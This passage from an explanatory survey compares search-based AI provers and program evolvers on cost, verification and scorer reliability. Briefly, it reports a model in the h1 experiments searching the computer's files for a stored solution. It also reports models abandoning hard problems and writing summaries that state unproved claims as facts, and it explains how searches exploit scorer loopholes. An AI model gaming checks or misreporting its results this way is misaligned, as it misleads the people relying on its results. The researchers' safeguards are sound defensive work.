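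One of these comparisons involves AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), its full version evolves a population of partial proofs. Language models modify these proofs and can call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. Its basic version is a plain loop. The table covers five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all attempted with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gives costs averaged over successful runs.

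| Method | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic loop, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full system | 76% | $317 |

The five problems are those that every system solved at least once. The full system also solved a sixth, Erdős problem 125, on which all sixteen h1 attempts failed. *Eureka* (2026) notes a similar pattern in the original Nexus study, where the basic loop solved all nine problems that the full system solved but cost more on the hardest ones. Structured search may help most on problems at the limit of a model's ability, but this evidence comes from very few problems.

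The loop solved 598 of the 672 undergraduate competition problems in PutnamBench with the DeepSeek V4 Flash model, at about $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, which plans a proof as a network of lemmas, solved 597 with the same model at about $1.47 per problem. The loop solved all 672 with a stronger model and extra attempts at the last two problems.

These results do not settle whether tree search beats sampling whole proofs, because the loop revises one proof many times instead of drawing independent ones. The closest comparison at equal model size is between two 1.7-billion-parameter provers on miniF2F. Wang and colleagues report that their tree search solved 79.9 per cent of the problems and that Kimina-Prover, which writes whole proofs, solved 76.6 per cent. Both had 32 attempts, but one tree search attempt can take thousands of iterations. Kripner and Straka call it an open question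 whether search with small models can compete with large language models at equal computation.

In a plain loop, the language model also serves as the process evaluator, since it decides whether to continue or abandon an approach. Moalla and colleagues observed errors in both directions. Models gave up on problems because they seemed too hard, and summaries presented unproved claims as facts. The researchers rewrote the instructions to discourage both. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with these detailed instructions did better than six with one-line instructions. The detailed instructions also contained other advice, so the gain does not measure the effect of discouraging these errors alone.

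### The price of failure

The costs in the table exclude groups of attempts that never produced a proof. When Moalla and colleagues included their own failed groups, the cost of reaching 82.5 per cent rose from $121 to $138. The difference is small because most of these searches succeed.

The cost of failed searches can be much larger on unsolved problems. The same researchers tried 236 statements listed as open and settled eight. If every search had cost $150, the limit they set for single attempts on the Erdős problems, the average cost per solution would have been about $4,400, whereas counting only the successful searches would give $150. Without the cost of failures, readers cannot tell whether a search has become tractable or its developers have simply paid for a very long one.

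### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement expresses the intended theorem. AlphaProof's developers trained a language model to translate problems into Lean. A panel of experts judged its translations correct for 60 per cent of 50 IMO problems, but for only a third of the combinatorics problems. Wrong translations did little harm in training, because AlphaProof can learn from proving any formal statement. Experts wrote the statements by hand for the 2024 competition, where a wrong translation would have mattered.

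Human translations contain errors too. Hubert and colleagues corrected statements in miniF2F that were false or had contradictory assumptions. Contradictory assumptions are especially dangerous because any conclusion can be proved from them. Moalla and colleagues found several wrong statements in a public collection of formalised conjectures when their system produced suspiciously short disproofs. One of the wrong statements was a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis.

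Search tends to find such mistakes because a wrong statement is often much easier to settle than the intended one. Suppose 5 per cent of 236 open problems have faulty statements that are easy to prove or disprove, and the system solves eight of the others. About 12 of the 20 accepted results would then concern the wrong statement, even though every proof was valid. The statements behind accepted results therefore need more checking for hard problems than for easy ones.

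Sometimes the intended statement is unclear, and a proof checker cannot determine what it was. Aristotle, a prover that also combines tree search with a learned evaluator, produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728 in January 2026. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem's wording on the reference website had been vague, and it was unclear what Erdős had meant.

The software around the checker can also fail. Kripner and Straka found that an interactive interface to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they re-checked every result as a separate Lean file. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) mentions a since-fixed flaw in the kernel itself. In the h1 experiments, a model used its access to Lean to search the computer's files for a stored solution. Moalla and colleagues told the model that no solutions were stored there, and used a separate program to compare each final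 proof with the original statement and reject added assumptions. These safeguards do not help if the original statement was badly chosen.

### Programs scored by other programs

For many useful tasks that have no theorem to prove, a program can still score each candidate. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, uses language models to modify programs, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists matrix multiplication, circuit design and data-centre scheduling among AlphaEvolve's applications.

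Such a scorer can always compute the same number for the same input and still have loopholes. Suppose the task is to arrange distinct points so that certain distances are equal, and the scorer accepts distances that agree to nine decimal places. A search could then place several points almost on top of one another, so that their distances to any other point agree to that precision. Computing with exact numbers and requiring a minimum separation would close this loophole. A search that optimises the score directly is likely to find such loopholes, and a rising score does not show whether the search has found one or has made a real discovery.

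A strict scorer removes the exploit but may give the search no direction. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes one such search. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs, tried to improve the published bound of 0.3554 on a constant in complex analysis. Every candidate had to contain a Lean proof of its bound. Of the 103 programs tested over 100 generations, 88 proved the original value again, 15 failed, and none improved it. The language model mostly made cosmetic changes to its starting program. Since all the valid candidates had the same score, the scores could not guide the search towards a better proof.

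In Xu and colleagues' bidirectional evolutionary search, the model splits a task into smaller goals, each with its own check. A candidate's score combines its result on the whole task with its average result on the smaller goals. If the two are weighted equally, a candidate that fails the task but achieves one of two smaller goals scores 0.25 instead of 0. On three sets of open problems, the method did better than ShinkaEvolve and two similar systems.

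The smaller goals help the search only if they lead towards a solution. If the original scorer still makes the final decision, a misleading goal only wastes computation. For competition mathematics and programming, however, the model in this method also writes the final check, and the search returns whichever output scores highest on it, so a mistake in the check can lead to a wrong answer.

### Tests that miss errors

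A test suite is usually less strict than a proof checker because it covers only some inputs. A program that gives the wrong result on one input in 1,000 passes 100 random tests about 90 per cent of the time. Catching the error with 95 per cent probability takes about 3,000 random tests. Well-chosen tests can be far more efficient, but only for the kinds of error their author thought of.

When a model revises a program until it passes its tests, it removes the errors that the tests detect and leaves those they miss, so the remaining errors are harder to find. Further sampling cannot fix this, because false positives limit the accuracy that search can reach. A developer can estimate how many accepted programs are wrong by running them on a separate, larger set of tests that the search never used, but not from the pass rate on the original tests.

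Formal proofs offer a stronger check for some programs because they cover every input. A user of *Eureka*, a public proving service, can state in Lean what a program must do and ask for the program and a proof that it does so. The service completed 850 of 866 program-verification tasks. The user can still state the requirement badly, however. For example, requiring only that a sorting program return its output in order also allows a program that always returns an empty list.

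### A small value model that guides a search agent

For many questions, no program can check the answer. In *KARL*, Databricks AI Research (2026) trained a language model to answer such questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. In the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, the model must identify something that satisfies several conditions, using evidence scattered across about 100,000 documents.

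The developers then trained a second model, with 4 billion parameters, to predict from an unfinished attempt whether the final answer will be right. Its prediction directly estimates the true value V*. They minimised cross-entropy, which penalises errors on small probabilities more heavily than squared error does. Predicting 0.03 where V* is 0.01 adds about 12 times as much penalty as predicting 0.52 where V* is 0.50.

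At every step, the agent generates two possible next steps and keeps the one with the higher predicted chance of success. It never returns to the other. The developers ran 17 such searches per question and combined the answers by a vote weighted by each answer's predicted chance of being right. Accuracy on 230 questions rose from 59.6 per cent for a single unguided attempt to 70.4 per cent.

The weighted vote did better than returning the answer with the highest single score, as expected if some high scores are errors. Suppose one attempt gives a wrong answer with a score of 0.95, and three attempts give the right answer with scores of 0.5 each. Choosing the highest score returns the wrong answer, while the weighted vote returns the right one because its scores total 1.5. The weighted vote also beat an unweighted one, so the scores added some information beyond how often each answer appeared.

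Much of the gain may come from running more attempts. A closely related version of the agent without a value model reached 69.5 per cent by making 20 attempts, then reading all the answers and writing a final one. With 230 questions, each result has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 0.9-point difference between the two results is negligible. To isolate the benefit of choosing steps, the developers would have to compare guided and unguided attempts from the same agent, using the same amount of computation and the same voting method.

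Almost 30 per cent of the answers were still wrong after the guided search. In a separate analysis of 87 questions for which the main version of the agent had found every required document, 29 per cent of its attempts gave a wrong answer, so finding the right documents would not have been enough to fix this. Training also made the agent more likely to give up early. The developers suggest that it may have learned a false association between short searches and correct answers.

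### Judging informal proofs

Learned judges can also check mathematical proofs in ordinary language, so the system doesn't have to translate every step into Lean. In the Numina system, as Moalla and colleagues describe it, a language model writes an informal proof and a learned judge criticises it, and the two repeat this until the proof is ready to guide a Lean prover. Since Lean checks the result, a mistake by the informal judge can only waste the prover's time.

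Numina solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, but only 4 without the informal component. This difference can't all be credited to the verifier, because the full system used additional language models, and one of them, GPT-5.2, solved all 12 on its own in the h1 loop.

When the informal proof is the final output, the judge's errors can reach the user. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia found an informal solution to the main case of Erdős problem 1051. *LeanMarathon* (2026) later formalized the paper containing it in 8,513 lines of Lean, with no gaps. This confirms the theorem, but one success doesn't show how often such an agent accepts a wrong proof.

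Automatic translation into Lean could help measure that rate. A developer could translate a random sample of the informal proofs that a judge had accepted and have people check the formal statements. Each proof that Lean accepts would confirm the judge's verdict. A failed translation could mean either that the proof is wrong or that the translator isn't good enough, so experts would have to examine those cases. The sample should include proofs that took many attempts to find, where *Mining or Synthesis?* reports more false positives.
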